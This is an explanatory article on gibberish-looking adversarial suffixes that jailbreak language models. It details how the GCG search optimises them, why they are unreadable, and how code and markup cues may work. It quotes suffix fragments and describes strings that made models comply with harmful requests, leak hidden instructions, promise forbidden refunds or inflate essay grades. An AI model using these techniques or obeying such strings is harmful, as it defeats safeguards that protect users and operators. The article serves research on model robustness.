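# Gibberish-looking adversarial suffixes: why language models respond to them and what they reveal about model representations

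## What adversarial suffixes are and how a language model reads them

An adversarial suffix is text added to the end of a request to a language model to change how the model responds. Automated search finds this text, which usually looks like a jumble of stray brackets, scraps of code and markup, and words from several languages. Most of the research concerns suffixes that make a chat model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Adversarial suffixes belong to a wider class called *gibberish prompts*, which are machine-optimised inputs that people cannot read but that reliably produce a given output, harmful or not.

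*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) prints part of one such suffix, "restored into one sentence grammar using proper colon". *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, quotes a longer string with the same words at its centre, except that "ten" replaces "one". Success rates are available only for the 2023 suffixes as a group. Across 388 harmful requests, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 complied with 1.8% without a suffix and 47.4% with the best single suffix added. The rate rose from 8% to 34.5% for GPT-4 and from zero to 36.1% for Google's PaLM-2. Anthropic's Claude 2's rate hardly changed, at 1.8%. The search that produced the suffixes used only smaller open models.

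Kolter (2023), one of the researchers behind the method, demonstrated a suffix on GPT-3.5 to an audience in December 2023, in *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. He warned beforehand that it worked about half the time, and it worked on the first try. Metz (2023) reported in *The New York Times* that the companies could block particular suffixes, but that the researchers knew of no way to stop all such attacks.

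The phrase "restored into one sentence grammar" gives a human reader no reason to grant a request, yet it can affect whether a model does. The explanation has to lie in what the model computes from the text.

### From a string to a reply

A language model works on *tokens*, not letters. A tokeniser splits the text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, each a word, part of a word or a symbol, and the model looks up a vector of numbers for each piece, called its *embedding*. A closing bracket has an embedding, just as "tutorial" does. This process does not check whether the text makes sense. Any sequence of tokens is a valid input, so the model always computes a continuation, even for gibberish.

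In a chat product, the user's text is only part of that input. The software wraps it in a *chat template*, fixed tokens that mark where the system's, the user's and the assistant's text begins and ends. The developer's standing instructions usually come first, followed by a marker that opens the user's turn, the request, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn. An adversarial suffix comes at the end of the user's text, so the template's closing tokens always separate it from the reply, and the user cannot change them. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) point out in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* that this makes attacks harder than in earlier work, which often assumed the attacker controlled the last tokens before the output.

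From everything so far, the model computes a probability for each possible next token. Write $x_{1:n}$ for the first $n$ tokens and $p(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1:n})$ for the probability of the next one. The probability of a whole stretch of $H$ tokens is then a product:

$$p(x_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}) = \prod_{i=1}^{H} p(x_{n+i} \mid x_{1:n+i-1})$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that the token "Sure" has probability 0.01 after a harmful request, and that the next two tokens of a compliant opening have probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 once "Sure" is there. The whole opening then has probability 0.0072. If a suffix raises the probability of "Sure" to 0.6 and doesn't change the other two, the opening's probability rises to 0.432.

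The model has many layers, often several dozen, between the embeddings and these probabilities. Each token position has a vector, called the *residual stream*, that starts as the embedding. Each layer computes an update from the current vectors and adds it to them. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for each vocabulary entry, then converts the scores into probabilities. Researchers who ask what a model "represents" are mostly studying these vectors. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in this vector space, so that a vector's component along a direction measures how strongly the concept is present. One of these directions, the *refusal direction*, largely determines whether a chat model declines a request.

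*Attention* is the part of each layer that moves information from one position to another. At every position, the model computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector from each position up to and including its own. It turns these comparisons into weights that add up to one and uses them to average a third set of vectors, the values. Each layer runs many of these operations, called heads, in parallel. Because the weights add up to one, any attention to a suffix reduces the attention to other tokens. A position can use information only from itself and earlier positions, so a suffix doesn't change the model's internal vectors for the request before it. It can change only the vectors at its own tokens and the ones after it, which are the template's closing tokens and the reply.

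Language models learn to refuse late in training. Developers first pre-train a model to predict the next token on a huge body of text, on the order of ten trillion tokens by Kolter's guess. They then fine-tune it on dialogues, including some in which the assistant answers a harmful request with an apology. From a modest number of these examples, the model generalises to harmful requests it has not seen. Kolter thinks this training erases none of the model's knowledge and has only "plastered over" it with an intention not to reveal it. The compliant reply is still possible, but fine-tuning has made it very unlikely after that particular input, and adding a suffix changes the input.

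The same next-token probabilities yield a measure of how strange a text is to a model, its *perplexity*. For a text of $N$ tokens:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x_{1:N}) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1})\right)$$

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model. If the model gives four tokens of ordinary prose probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, about 2.8. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among roughly three equally likely tokens. Four tokens of gibberish with probabilities of 0.001, 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.0001 have a perplexity of about 3,160. Optimised suffixes tend to have high perplexity, but perplexity doesn't measure whether a text has meaning. A password is hard to predict but means something to its owner, and nonsense becomes easy to predict if it repeats often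 enough.

### Three senses of "interpret"

It is common to write that a model "interprets" a gibberish suffix as an instruction, and the word can carry three quite different claims.

In the *causal* sense, the string reliably produces a behaviour. Adding the string and counting the replies can establish this, and the success rates above do so for GPT-3.5. In the *content* sense, the string has a meaning that could be put into words, such as "answer the question and start with Sure". A natural test is to write that message in plain English and see whether it has the same effect. In the *representational* sense, the model's internal vectors for the gibberish resemble those for some readable text, which can be checked by comparing activations. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others, and much confusion in the literature comes from treating them as the same.

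An adversarial string's effect may not come from its meaning, even when the string is a plain English word. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) attacked models that judge whether one sentence entails a second, contradicts it or does neither. When they put "nobody" in front of the second sentence, one model labelled 99.43% of the true entailments as contradictions. The words "tv" and "naked", which negate nothing, did nearly as much damage, cutting the same model's accuracy on entailments from about 89% to 1.45% and 3.77%. All three words occurred mostly in contradictions in the training data, and the model had learned the association.

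*FlipJev* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a much newer system, Jev, a model that returns decisions about documents. It examines whether suffixes that flip Jev's answers work because Jev obeys them or because it reacts to particular words. In one set of searches, the strongest starting string made no request and only asked whether "no" was accurate. The researchers also added a boundary instruction to the prompt, which should have weakened any command inserted with the document, but the suffixes flipped 155 of 264 documents with the instruction and 122 without it. So even a readable suffix can work for reasons other than what it says.

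Some gibberish does contain suggestive words. One fragment that Zou and colleagues found includes "please reiterate the first sentence by putting Sure", which is close to what their search was trying to achieve. They add that other suffixes, including the one about the colon, show no such structure. Marks and colleagues accept that the colon string causes the model to comply, but they doubt that it makes compliance any more plausible for the Assistant character the model plays. They suspect that it exploits something like a software bug.

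*From Stories to Features* (2026) provides the most direct recent evidence of how suffixes affect a model's representations. The researchers optimised suffixes for two standard collections of harmful requests and recorded the model's activations at the last template token before the reply, with and without the suffix. They then looked for the concept vectors whose activation had changed most. Across models, the suffixes moved the activations towards concepts the researchers had given labels such as "harmful-content generation" and "secret disclosure". In the open model Qwen3-8B, one of the three largest shifts was towards fulfilling a request written in cipher.

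That last result is intriguing because a cipher is a text that looks like noise but has a message. The result still falls short of translating the suffix, though. The vector at that position reflects both the request and the suffix, and a model about to comply with a harmful request might show much the same shift whatever the cause. A shift in activations also doesn't prove that it produced the reply. To show that, researchers need a *causal intervention*, in which they change the activation themselves and see whether the behaviour changes with it.

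### Before GCG

Inputs of this kind first drew attention in image recognition. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change $r$ to an image $x$ that would make a classifier $f$ return a chosen wrong label $l$:

$$\text{minimise } \lVert r \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to } f(x+r) = l$$

with every pixel kept in its valid range. They found that the change could be too faint to notice. With an average distortion of about 0.0065, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, a leading network of the day labelled a whole series of different pictures "ostrich". They named such inputs *adversarial examples*. Ordinary noise behaves quite differently. Handwritten digits under so much random noise that people could hardly read them still came out right 51% of the time, while much cleaner adversarial digits fooled the network every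 time. A fair share of the adversarial images also misled networks with a different design or different training data.

Szegedy and colleagues thought adversarial images lay in pockets that random sampling would seldom hit. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed a simpler cause, that the networks behave too much like linear functions. In a linear function, many tiny input changes that each push the output the same way add up to a large change in it.

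Swapping one token for another in a text is always visible, so Wallace and colleagues did not try to hide their changes. They searched for short strings that would work in front of any input, which they named *universal adversarial triggers*. Putting "zoning tapping fiennes" before positive film reviews cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%, even though the search had excluded every word with an obvious emotional charge. Accuracy fell further as triggers got longer, from 46% with one word to 13% with ten. They also found a nonsensical six-token trigger that led GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to produce explicitly racist text in 63 of 100 samples. The same trigger worked nearly as well on a version of GPT-2 three times the size.

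A year later, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) used the same kind of search for a benign purpose in *AutoPrompt*. They wanted to know what a model had learned from pre-training alone. They took RoBERTa, a model that fills in blanks, and searched for tokens to place between a film review and the blank, so that the word it filled in would show whether the review was positive. With the best string, "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", RoBERTa classified 91.4% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% with a sensible prompt that the researchers had written by hand. Gibberish is therefore not limited to attacks and can also draw out a model's real abilities.

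Automated search at first rarely succeeded against chat models with refusal training. In June 2023, Carlini and colleagues reported results for two existing methods, ARCA and GBDA, each of which could use up to 30 tokens to make a model emit a short toxic phrase. With the tokens placed after the question, ARCA succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2 and 8% on Vicuna, an open chat model with refusal training. GBDA succeeded 1% of the time on Vicuna.

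The attacks on Vicuna could have failed because the model was robust or because the searches were weak. To find out which, Carlini and colleagues built test cases on GPT-2 that they knew from brute-force search had solutions. ARCA solved 11.1% of them and GBDA 3.1%. Even with ten times as many tokens to work with, ARCA solved only 30.6%. The failed attacks were therefore weak evidence of the models' safety. Results from chat models that also accept images likewise suggested that the text searches were the problem. Pixels can vary smoothly, which makes them far easier to optimise than text, and attacks through images succeeded every time. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text search would break aligned models too.

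About a month later, in July, Zou and colleagues published GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), a modest change to the AutoPrompt search. A single GCG suffix made Meta's Llama-2 chat model comply with 84% of harmful requests not used in the search, compared with 35% for a suffix found by AutoPrompt.

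## How automated search finds a suffix and why the result is gibberish

GCG changes a suffix one token at a time, so it needs a score that separates a slightly better suffix from a slightly worse one. Zou and colleagues used the probability that the model begins its reply with an *affirmative opening*, a compliant first sentence such as "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. GCG searches for the suffix that maximizes this probability. Whether the model complies would be a poor score, because nearly every suffix fails and each check requires generating a whole reply.

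Write $r$ for the request with its chat template, $s$ for the suffix and $t$ for the target opening. The quantity to minimise, called the *loss*, is

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\log p(t \mid r, s)$$

A loss of zero would mean the model was certain to begin its reply with the target. In the invented example above, a suffix raised an opening's probability from 0.0072 to 0.432, which lowers the loss from 4.93 to 0.84 (using natural logarithms). Because the researchers fix the target in advance, they can compute the loss in a single pass through the model, without generating any text.

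The loss depends only on the opening of the reply. Carlini and colleagues had already found that a model that begins a reply with harmful text tends to continue it, and GCG relies on that tendency. Zou and colleagues also considered other targets. A complete harmful answer would be too narrow, since many different answers would work and each fits only one request. The word "Sure" alone would be too loose, because a suffix that told the model to forget the request and tell a joke might also produce a reply beginning with "Sure". Restating the request in the target makes that less likely.

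The reply's opening is only a proxy for compliance. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) compares measuring success by the reply's first words with having GPT-4o judge the whole reply. Checking only the first words gave much higher success rates on every model. Some replies evidently begin with the wording the search targeted but contain nothing harmful.

### One step of the search

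In the 2023 experiments, the suffix had 20 tokens, and the attacked models, Vicuna and Llama-2, have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 possible single-token swaps. Testing every swap and making the best one would be ideal, but each test requires running the model, so GCG uses calculus to choose which swaps to test.

Calculus needs quantities that vary smoothly, and there is nothing halfway between two tokens. The way round this is to write each token as a *one-hot vector*, a list of 32,000 numbers with a one in the token's own place and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying this list by the model's table of embeddings gives the token's embedding. The loss is then a smooth function of the numbers in the list, even though most such lists correspond to no token. One backward computation through the model gives the slope of the loss with respect to every number in every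 list. If $g_v$ is the slope for token $v$ at some position, and token $u$ is there now, the predicted effect of the swap is

$$\mathcal{L}(\text{with } v) - \mathcal{L}(\text{with } u) \approx g_v - g_u$$

At each position, GCG shortlists the 256 tokens with the most negative slopes, which look the most promising. This leaves 20 × 256 = 5,120 possible swaps. GCG draws 512 of them at random, runs the model on each resulting suffix to get the true loss, and makes the swap with the lowest loss. It then computes new slopes and repeats, 500 times in these experiments.

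Each step tests fewer than one in a thousand of the possible swaps, but the full search still takes a lot of computation. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) estimate that optimising a suffix on two models takes 513,000 model evaluations. That matches 500 steps, each with 512 tests and one slope computation per model. By their estimate, attacks on image classifiers take five or six orders of magnitude less computation.

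AutoPrompt, the older method, uses the same slopes and also tests its candidates, but at each step it tests changes to only one position, while GCG spreads its tests over the whole suffix. This difference mattered more than Zou and colleagues expected. They gave each method 20 tokens to make Vicuna-7B output a particular harmful string word for word. GCG succeeded on 88 of 100 strings and AutoPrompt on 25. PEZ and GBDA, which optimise continuous quantities and then convert them to tokens, succeeded on none. On Llama-2, GCG succeeded on 57, AutoPrompt on 3 and the other two on none. AutoPrompt nearly matched GCG on the easier task of getting Vicuna to comply in any form with a single request, reaching 95% against GCG's 99%.

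These results are for small models from 2023, and *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* reports that success falls as models get larger. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) found that success rates also change when the optimised tokens come before the request instead of after it, and that neither position was better on all five of the small open models they tested.

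### Why the slopes are only a rough guide

A slope describes the effect of a very small change, but swapping a token is a big one. Suppose the loss depended on a single number $z$ as $(z-1)^2$, and the current token sat at $z=0$. The loss there is 1 and the slope is −2, so based on the slope, a token at $z=3$ should lower the loss by 6 and a token at $z=1$ should lower it by 2. In fact, the token at $z=3$ raises the loss to 4, and the token at $z=1$ lowers it to 0. Choosing by slope alone would pick the token at $z=3$, while GCG would compute the actual loss for both and pick the token at $z=1$.

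Zou and colleagues call these slopes "highly noisy". Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) measured the noise in *ADAPT*, where they used GCG for a harmless purpose, to find prompts that strongly activate a chosen direction inside Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. For 50 directions, they replayed earlier searches and drew extra swaps from the 1,024 best-ranked tokens. Swaps near the top of that list improved the prompt hardly more often than swaps near the bottom. But the largest improvements clustered near the top, which is enough for GCG because it needs only one very good candidate out of 512 at each step.

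The same experiment gives some evidence that the shortlist is not to blame for all the punctuation in adversarial suffixes. Cardoso and colleagues drew swaps from the model's own next-token predictions, and many of the swaps that helped ranked very poorly by slope. The worst-ranked were mostly punctuation and formatting tokens, so the slopes seem to underrate these symbols rather than favour them. The result may not carry over to searches for a compliant reply, because this search targeted an internal direction.

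### Where the gibberish comes from

The loss contains the probability of the opening given the suffix. It doesn't contain the probability of the suffix itself, so a suffix gains nothing by being good English. Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, make this omission their explanation of unreadable prompts. They studied the harmless problem of starting from an answer $a$ and searching for a question $q$ that leads a model to it. By Bayes' rule,

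$$-\log p(q \mid a) = -\log p(a \mid q) - \log p(q) + \text{constant}$$

The first term on the right is the loss GCG minimises. The second term measures how unnatural the question is, and plain GCG leaves it out.

Rough figures show how much the second term would matter. In *Fluent dreaming for language models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) report that short stretches of ordinary text have a negative log-probability of 3.7 per token under the open model Pythia-12B. Twenty such tokens total 74, while twenty tokens as improbable as the gibberish in the perplexity example above total about 161. The suffix in the invented example lowered the loss by 4.1. With both terms at full weight, the 87 extra units of unnaturalness would far outweigh that gain, but plain GCG counts only the gain.

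A search that does not select for fluency could end on a fluent string only by luck, and fluent strings are extremely rare. Thompson and colleagues count a 12-token prompt as within the range of natural text if its cross-entropy is below 6 nats per token, a generous limit that corresponds to a perplexity of about 400. Each such prompt has a probability of at least $e^{-72}$. Probabilities cannot add up to more than one, so there are at most $e^{72}$ of these prompts, or about $2 \times 10^{31}$. Pythia's vocabulary has roughly 50,000 tokens, which makes about $2 \times 10^{56}$ possible strings of 12 tokens. Fewer than one in $10^{25}$ is readable even by this loose standard. Even if a readable string were a billion times as likely to work as an unreadable one, the unreadable strings that work would outnumber the readable ones by more than $10^{16}$ to one.

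We can't predict where GCG ends up from the count alone, because it doesn't draw strings at random. But changing one token at a time makes readable text even less likely, because a phrase has its full effect only once all its words are in place. Suppose three particular words together would lower the loss by 2, but the first of them, added to the junk already in the suffix, lowers it by only 0.1. If a stray bracket lowers it by 0.2, GCG takes the bracket. It then computes the next slopes with the bracket in place, so it chooses later swaps to fit around it.

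The accidents differ from run to run. When Cardoso and colleagues started several searches from the same prompt, the typical spread in final activation was a fifth of the strongest activation they had recorded for natural text. Zou and colleagues report anecdotally that suffixes optimised on several requests and several models at once more often have some recognisable structure. This is consistent with the same account, since a lucky fit between one bracket and one request is unlikely to help with two dozen others.

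### Adding a reward for fluency

If the missing term explains the gibberish, putting it back should produce readable prompts. Thompson and colleagues ran a version of GCG with different weights on fluency. One of their tests was to make "dog" the next word Pythia-12B would produce, without using "dog" in the prompt. These are some of the prompts from their runs:

| Prompt | How many times likelier "dog" is than the next-best word | Perplexity |
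|---|---|---|
| `animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your` | 2.6 | 91 |
| `canine not running is shown by 1. >The` | 26 | 208 |
| `canine not running="{{ shown standing1. > The` | 97 | 6,718 |
| `canine reading Bh triv ('/ de\> The` | 101 | 18,840 |

Much of the effect appears while the prompt is still half readable. Between the last two rows, perplexity nearly triples but "dog" gains almost nothing. A search that doesn't score fluency will always accept a large rise in perplexity for even a small gain.

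In a different kind of task, a readable prompt worked about as well as gibberish. *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2022) describes a search for five tokens that would help GPT-2 judge whether a film review was positive. Without a prompt, GPT-2 was right 66.5% of the time. A search without a fluency term found a string containing "disgusting" and "Rated" among broken characters, which had a perplexity above a million and raised accuracy to 87.6%. With the fluency term, the search found `Kubrick, "The Shining`, which had a perplexity of 13 and gave an accuracy of 87.5%. The broken characters were therefore a by-product of the search and weren't needed for the gain in accuracy.

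The Kubrick prompt was one of the best results. When Shi and colleagues averaged over many runs with ten tokens, a light fluency term raised accuracy on all three of their tasks, including from 75.3% to 86.4% on product reviews. But most of the prompts were still gibberish, though milder, and those for film reviews had a typical perplexity of around 19,000.

Adding a fluency term to GCG itself has mostly made the search less effective. Jain and colleagues added one to the search for adversarial suffixes to test whether an attacker could get past a filter for improbable text. As they gave fluency more weight, the success rate soon fell below that of the same harmful requests with no suffix. Cardoso and colleagues found that heavier fluency penalties weakened the search for every kind of direction in their harder test set.

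Nando Tezoh and colleagues tried the same two-term objective with different search methods. On 371 question-and-answer pairs, plain GCG found prompts that made the answer more probable than the real question did but were far from natural language. Adding the second term lowered the answer's probability to about the level of the real question. The prompts were still clearly less natural than real questions, and the researchers still class them as "pseudoprompts". Their own method, which starts from a fluent question and proposes changes from a language model's predictions, came closest to natural text but made the answer slightly less probable. The missing term is therefore only part of the explanation, because GCG has trouble reaching fluent text even when the objective rewards it.

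For the same reason, the failure that Jain and colleagues saw, which they attribute to the optimiser, is weak evidence that no readable suffix would work. Zou and colleagues note that people were writing readable jailbreaks by hand before GCG existed, so readable text can overcome refusal training.

### Unreadable and meaningless are different things

The suffixes are unreadable because of how the search works. Its loss doesn't measure fluency, unreadable strings vastly outnumber readable ones, and the search changes one token at a time. None of these causes depends on what the model does with the string. GCG would probably return gibberish even if only strings with a definite message worked, as long as bad spelling and stray symbols didn't destroy the message.

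Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment close to this case in *Prompts have evil twins*. They had Vicuna write 100 replies to each of a set of ordinary prompts, then used GCG to search for another prompt that made those replies as probable as possible. For "Name two ways to aerate soil", the search returned `Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno`. When they showed GPT-4 the replies and asked it to guess the prompt, it suggested "How can I aerate soil in my garden?" They then measured how much each prompt's replies differed from the original's, with zero meaning no difference. The garbled prompt scored 3.7 and GPT-4's scored 19.4.

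The garbled prompt keeps information that the sensible one lost. It contains *két*, which is Hungarian for "two", and "ways" run together with some junk. The best searches in this study started from GPT-4's guess, so "aerate soil" may be left over from it, but "két" and "ways" cannot be. Other changes to the search gave similar evidence. When Melamed and colleagues removed about 15,000 tokens that do not occur in English text, the prompts had fewer odd characters and matched the originals about as well as before. A fluency penalty also reduced the strange tokens, but it made the match worse.

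Human raters can find content in such strings too. Cardoso and colleagues showed three raters, one of them an author, prompts that were each built to activate one of 60 internal directions in Gemma. Given a description of what the direction responds to, the raters scored how clearly the prompt showed it. Among plain GCG prompts, those that activated their direction more strongly tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.645. Adding a fluency penalty did not significantly change the scores. Content is easier to spot in these prompts, which target one known concept, than in a suffix built only to make the model start its reply by complying.

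Readable words can work for reasons other than their meaning, as with the suffixes that flipped Jev's answers. `Kubrick, "The Shining` is recognisable English but doesn't tell the model to judge a review. Shi and colleagues think prompts like it help by bringing up the right topic and evening out GPT-2's prior preference for one answer word over the other.

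## Brackets, code and markup: is the request read as quoted or embedded text?

Many published suffixes look like fragments of a program or web page, with unclosed brackets and empty comments. According to the *embedded-text hypothesis*, they work because brackets, closing quotation marks, comment marks and markup make the model continue the text as if the request, or its own reply, were part of a document, quotation or program where a refusal would not normally follow. Chat models learn to refuse a harmful request when a user puts it to an assistant, but their pre-training text also contained such requests without refusals, for example in a line of dialogue in a novel or in text stored in a program.

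The hypothesis has no clear author. Geiping, Stein and colleagues (2024) come closest to stating it in *Coercing LLMs to Do and Reveal (Almost) Anything*, where they describe several effects of this sort in optimised strings. The idea resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types a quotation mark and a comment mark into a web form and the database runs part of the entry as a command. David C warns against such comparisons in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. A language model only predicts the next token, so it can't keep commands and data strictly apart as a database can.

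The hypothesis can be written as a formula. Suppose the text so far could be either a chat or a document, and let $c$ be the weight that the model's predictions give to the chat. Then

$$p(\text{refusal}) = c \cdot p(\text{refusal} \mid \text{chat}) + (1-c) \cdot p(\text{refusal} \mid \text{document})$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that the model refuses a certain request 99% of the time in a chat and 5% of the time in a document. If $c$ is 0.98, it refuses 97% of the time overall. A suffix that lowers $c$ to 0.3 reduces this to 33%, even though the model still refuses 99% of the time when it reads the text as a chat. The formula describes how the model would behave if the hypothesis were true, but the model need not compute $c$ anywhere.

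Several things should then follow:

- Strings with brackets and other delimiters should work better than similar strings without them.
- The function of a delimiter should matter more than its identity. Replacing one opening bracket with another kind should do little harm, while closing the bracket should remove much of the effect.
- Replies should bear traces of the document, such as closing punctuation or more code, and might return to normal once the embedded passage ends.
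- Readable text that frames a request in the same way should also weaken refusals.
- The model's activations after the suffix should resemble its activations after embedded text, and undoing that change should bring the refusal back.

The last prediction has to be about positions after the request, since a suffix can't affect earlier ones. A closing quotation mark can therefore only change what the model computes from the request at those later positions.

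### What Geiping and colleagues found in optimised strings

Geiping and colleagues used GCG for many purposes besides harmful requests, mostly on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model. They found strings that made the model insult the user, promise a refund that its instructions forbade, reveal those instructions, or end the conversation at once. Another string raised the average length of its replies from 128 tokens to 6,019. The researchers then looked for strategies that recurred across the strings.

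The most prominent was what they call reprogramming, the use of commands and symbols from code. These are some of the fragments:

| Fragment | Ordinary function | What the whole string made the model do |
|---|---|---|
| `\newcommand` | Defines a new command in LaTeX, a typesetting language | Begin its reply with an insult |
| `RewriteRule` | Tells a web server to replace one address with another | Begin its reply with an insult |
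| `*/` | Ends a comment in C, Java and related languages | End the conversation at once |
| `<!--` | Starts a comment in a web page, which browsers do not display | Agree to a harmful request |
| `StackTrace` | Names a record of what a program was doing, often printed after an error | Reveal its hidden instructions |

Geiping and colleagues think these strings work because the model treats code as a domain with its own rules. Llama-2 has learned not to swear in conversation, but the output of a command is whatever the command defines. The model can't be following those rules strictly, though, because the string with `*/` closes a comment that was never opened, which a real compiler would reject. If code fragments lead the model to treat the text as a program, they must do it by loose association.

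The clearest evidence for the hypothesis comes from the replies. One 16-token string left open several brackets and a dollar sign, which starts a formula in LaTeX. Llama-2 replied with the insult and then `$}}))`, which closed them. It then wrote a question about the meaning of life and the word "Answer", as if continuing a list of questions. Geiping and colleagues saw many replies that closed brackets from the prompt, and the model often behaved normally afterwards. They call this *role hacking*, because the model seems to continue the user's text as if its own turn had not begun. It is a form of role confusion, in which a model fails to distinguish between text written by the system, the user and itself.

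Some models generated an insult and then a reply to it. After one string, Llama-2 produced the insult, closed the brackets and added text questioning whether "you're being serious or not". After another, it followed the insult with a made-up marker for the end of the system's text and an apology for being unable to comply with the request. Geiping and colleagues attribute some of these replies to role confusion, but they think that in other cases the model is commenting on what it has just written.

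Other strategies have less to do with embedding. Many strings switch languages, with keywords in German, Russian or Chinese. Two of the strings that make a model leak its hidden instructions contain a form of *erste*, German for "first". People had already found that requests in languages with little training data can get past refusals, but German, Russian and Chinese have plenty. Other strings contain direct commands, such as "write repeatedly", or mention imaginary people, as in "Caroline asks".

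The strings also contain *glitch tokens*, vocabulary entries that the model rarely or never met in training. They arise when developers build the tokeniser from text that differs from the training data. `Mediabestanden`, Dutch for "media files", was one of the most frequent tokens in the strings for Llama-2. The model has had little chance to learn a sensible embedding for such a token, so the token can have unpredictable effects. That would explain why a search selects it, without assuming that the model reads the request as quoted text or code.

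Geiping and colleagues are careful about all these strategies. They write that they "see no evidence that they are necessary".

### Which tokens make a model leak its instructions

They also ran a test that bears directly on the first prediction. They gave Llama-2 hidden instructions, including one never to reveal them, and searched for strings that would make the model repeat them anyway. They repeated the search with different sets of permitted tokens and tried the resulting strings on instructions not used in the search. Their measure of success was the average overlap between the reply and the hidden text.

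| Permitted tokens | Tokens in the set | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Latin (other scripts and symbols) | 6,090 | 0.82 |
| Non-alphabetic (punctuation, digits, symbols) | 1,582 | 0.80 |
| ASCII (unaccented letters, digits, keyboard symbols) | 25,420 | 0.73 |
| Chinese characters | 700 | 0.63 |
| ASCII without code tokens | 24,021 | 0.60 |
| English words | not reported | 0.25 |
| Single keyboard characters | 94 | 0.15 |

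Removing the code tokens from the ASCII set lowered success from 0.73 to 0.60, although they made up only about one token in eighteen. They included all brackets and dots, and keywords such as "insert". Together with the high score for non-alphabetic tokens, this is decent evidence that code symbols help with this task.

However, most of the effect survived without them, and Chinese characters did about as well. One Chinese string, which leaked the instructions 63% of the time, has no brackets but includes 原文 ("original text") and 前消息 ("previous message"), which look more like a garbled request for the earlier text than like markup.

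The 94 single characters gave the worst result even though they include every bracket on the keyboard, so access to brackets wasn't enough. The non-alphabetic set also has longer tokens, such as runs of brackets and slashes that are common in code. These may be more strongly associated with programs than a single bracket is, or they may be easier for the search to use.

The search affects all these figures. ASCII contains most of the common punctuation, so a perfect search with the ASCII set should have done about as well as one with the non-alphabetic set, if not better. The actual ASCII search did worse, presumably because GCG had to search through more poor options. The gap of 0.13 between ASCII with and without code tokens could also be partly a search effect.

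The results also depend on the task. Code is full of commands that print or copy text, so code symbols might be unusually good at making a model repeat its instructions. When Geiping and colleagues tried to make a car dealer's chatbot promise a refund, the order was reversed: a string made only of words worked every time, while one made only of non-alphabetic tokens worked 9.75% of the time. The contrast is large, though each figure comes from a single string. Promising a refund requires a particular sentence in the reply, which words can supply more easily than brackets can.

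Neither task involves getting a model to comply with a harmful request. Geiping and colleagues give one example of that, a non-alphabetic string that made Llama-2 begin with "Yeah sure", but they don't give its success rate. So symbols alone can sometimes overcome a refusal, but it isn't clear how often, or whether removing them from other suffixes would make the model refuse again.

### When a model mistakes a chat for something else

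Chat models don't always recognise a chat, which makes the hypothesis less far-fetched. Marks and colleagues report a case in which a user sent Claude Opus 4.5 only the text `{prompt}`. In code, curly brackets like these often mark where a program will insert something. Claude began its reply with three quotation marks, which end a long piece of text in Python, and continued with many lines of a script for sending prompts to Anthropic's models.

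Marks and colleagues suggest that the chat layout was ambiguous. Scripts of this kind contain the layout of a conversation inside a quoted string, with `{prompt}` where the user's message would go. Anyone who saw this in a training document would expect the quotation to end and the program to continue, and the model seems to have predicted the same.

Claude Opus 4.6 did something similar when the researchers gave it, without a chat template, a plain request for a poem about cats. It added a closing quotation mark, though none had been opened, and wrote the end of a Jupyter notebook, a type of file that combines code with text.

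Both replies close a quotation that the user never opened, which is the kind of output the hypothesis predicts. But neither input was harmful, so there was no refusal to overcome, and each reply is a single example. Marks and colleagues also don't apply this explanation to adversarial suffixes. They think `{prompt}` makes the model stop playing the Assistant, while under a suffix it still plays the Assistant, but badly.

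A study of essay grading gives better evidence that a boundary cue can cause a suffix's effect. In *Fooling LLM graders into giving better grades*, Yamamura and Ganguli (2024) had Llama-3.1-8B mark school essays and found a direction in its activations that predicted the top score. They then used GCG to find suffixes that would push the activations in that direction when added to an essay. After they removed tokens that contributed nothing, the three best suffixes all had the word "user" near the start. One contains "user Write one glowing praise".

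Yamamura and Ganguli removed one token at a time from each suffix and tested the results on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. Without "user", the suffixes raised grades much less. They suspected that the cause was Llama's chat template, which has the ordinary word "user" in the marker that opens the user's turn. To test this, they trained two copies of the pre-trained Llama-3.1-8B on about two million conversations. The only difference was that one copy's template had a newly invented token in place of "user". The suffixes raised grades far less in that copy.

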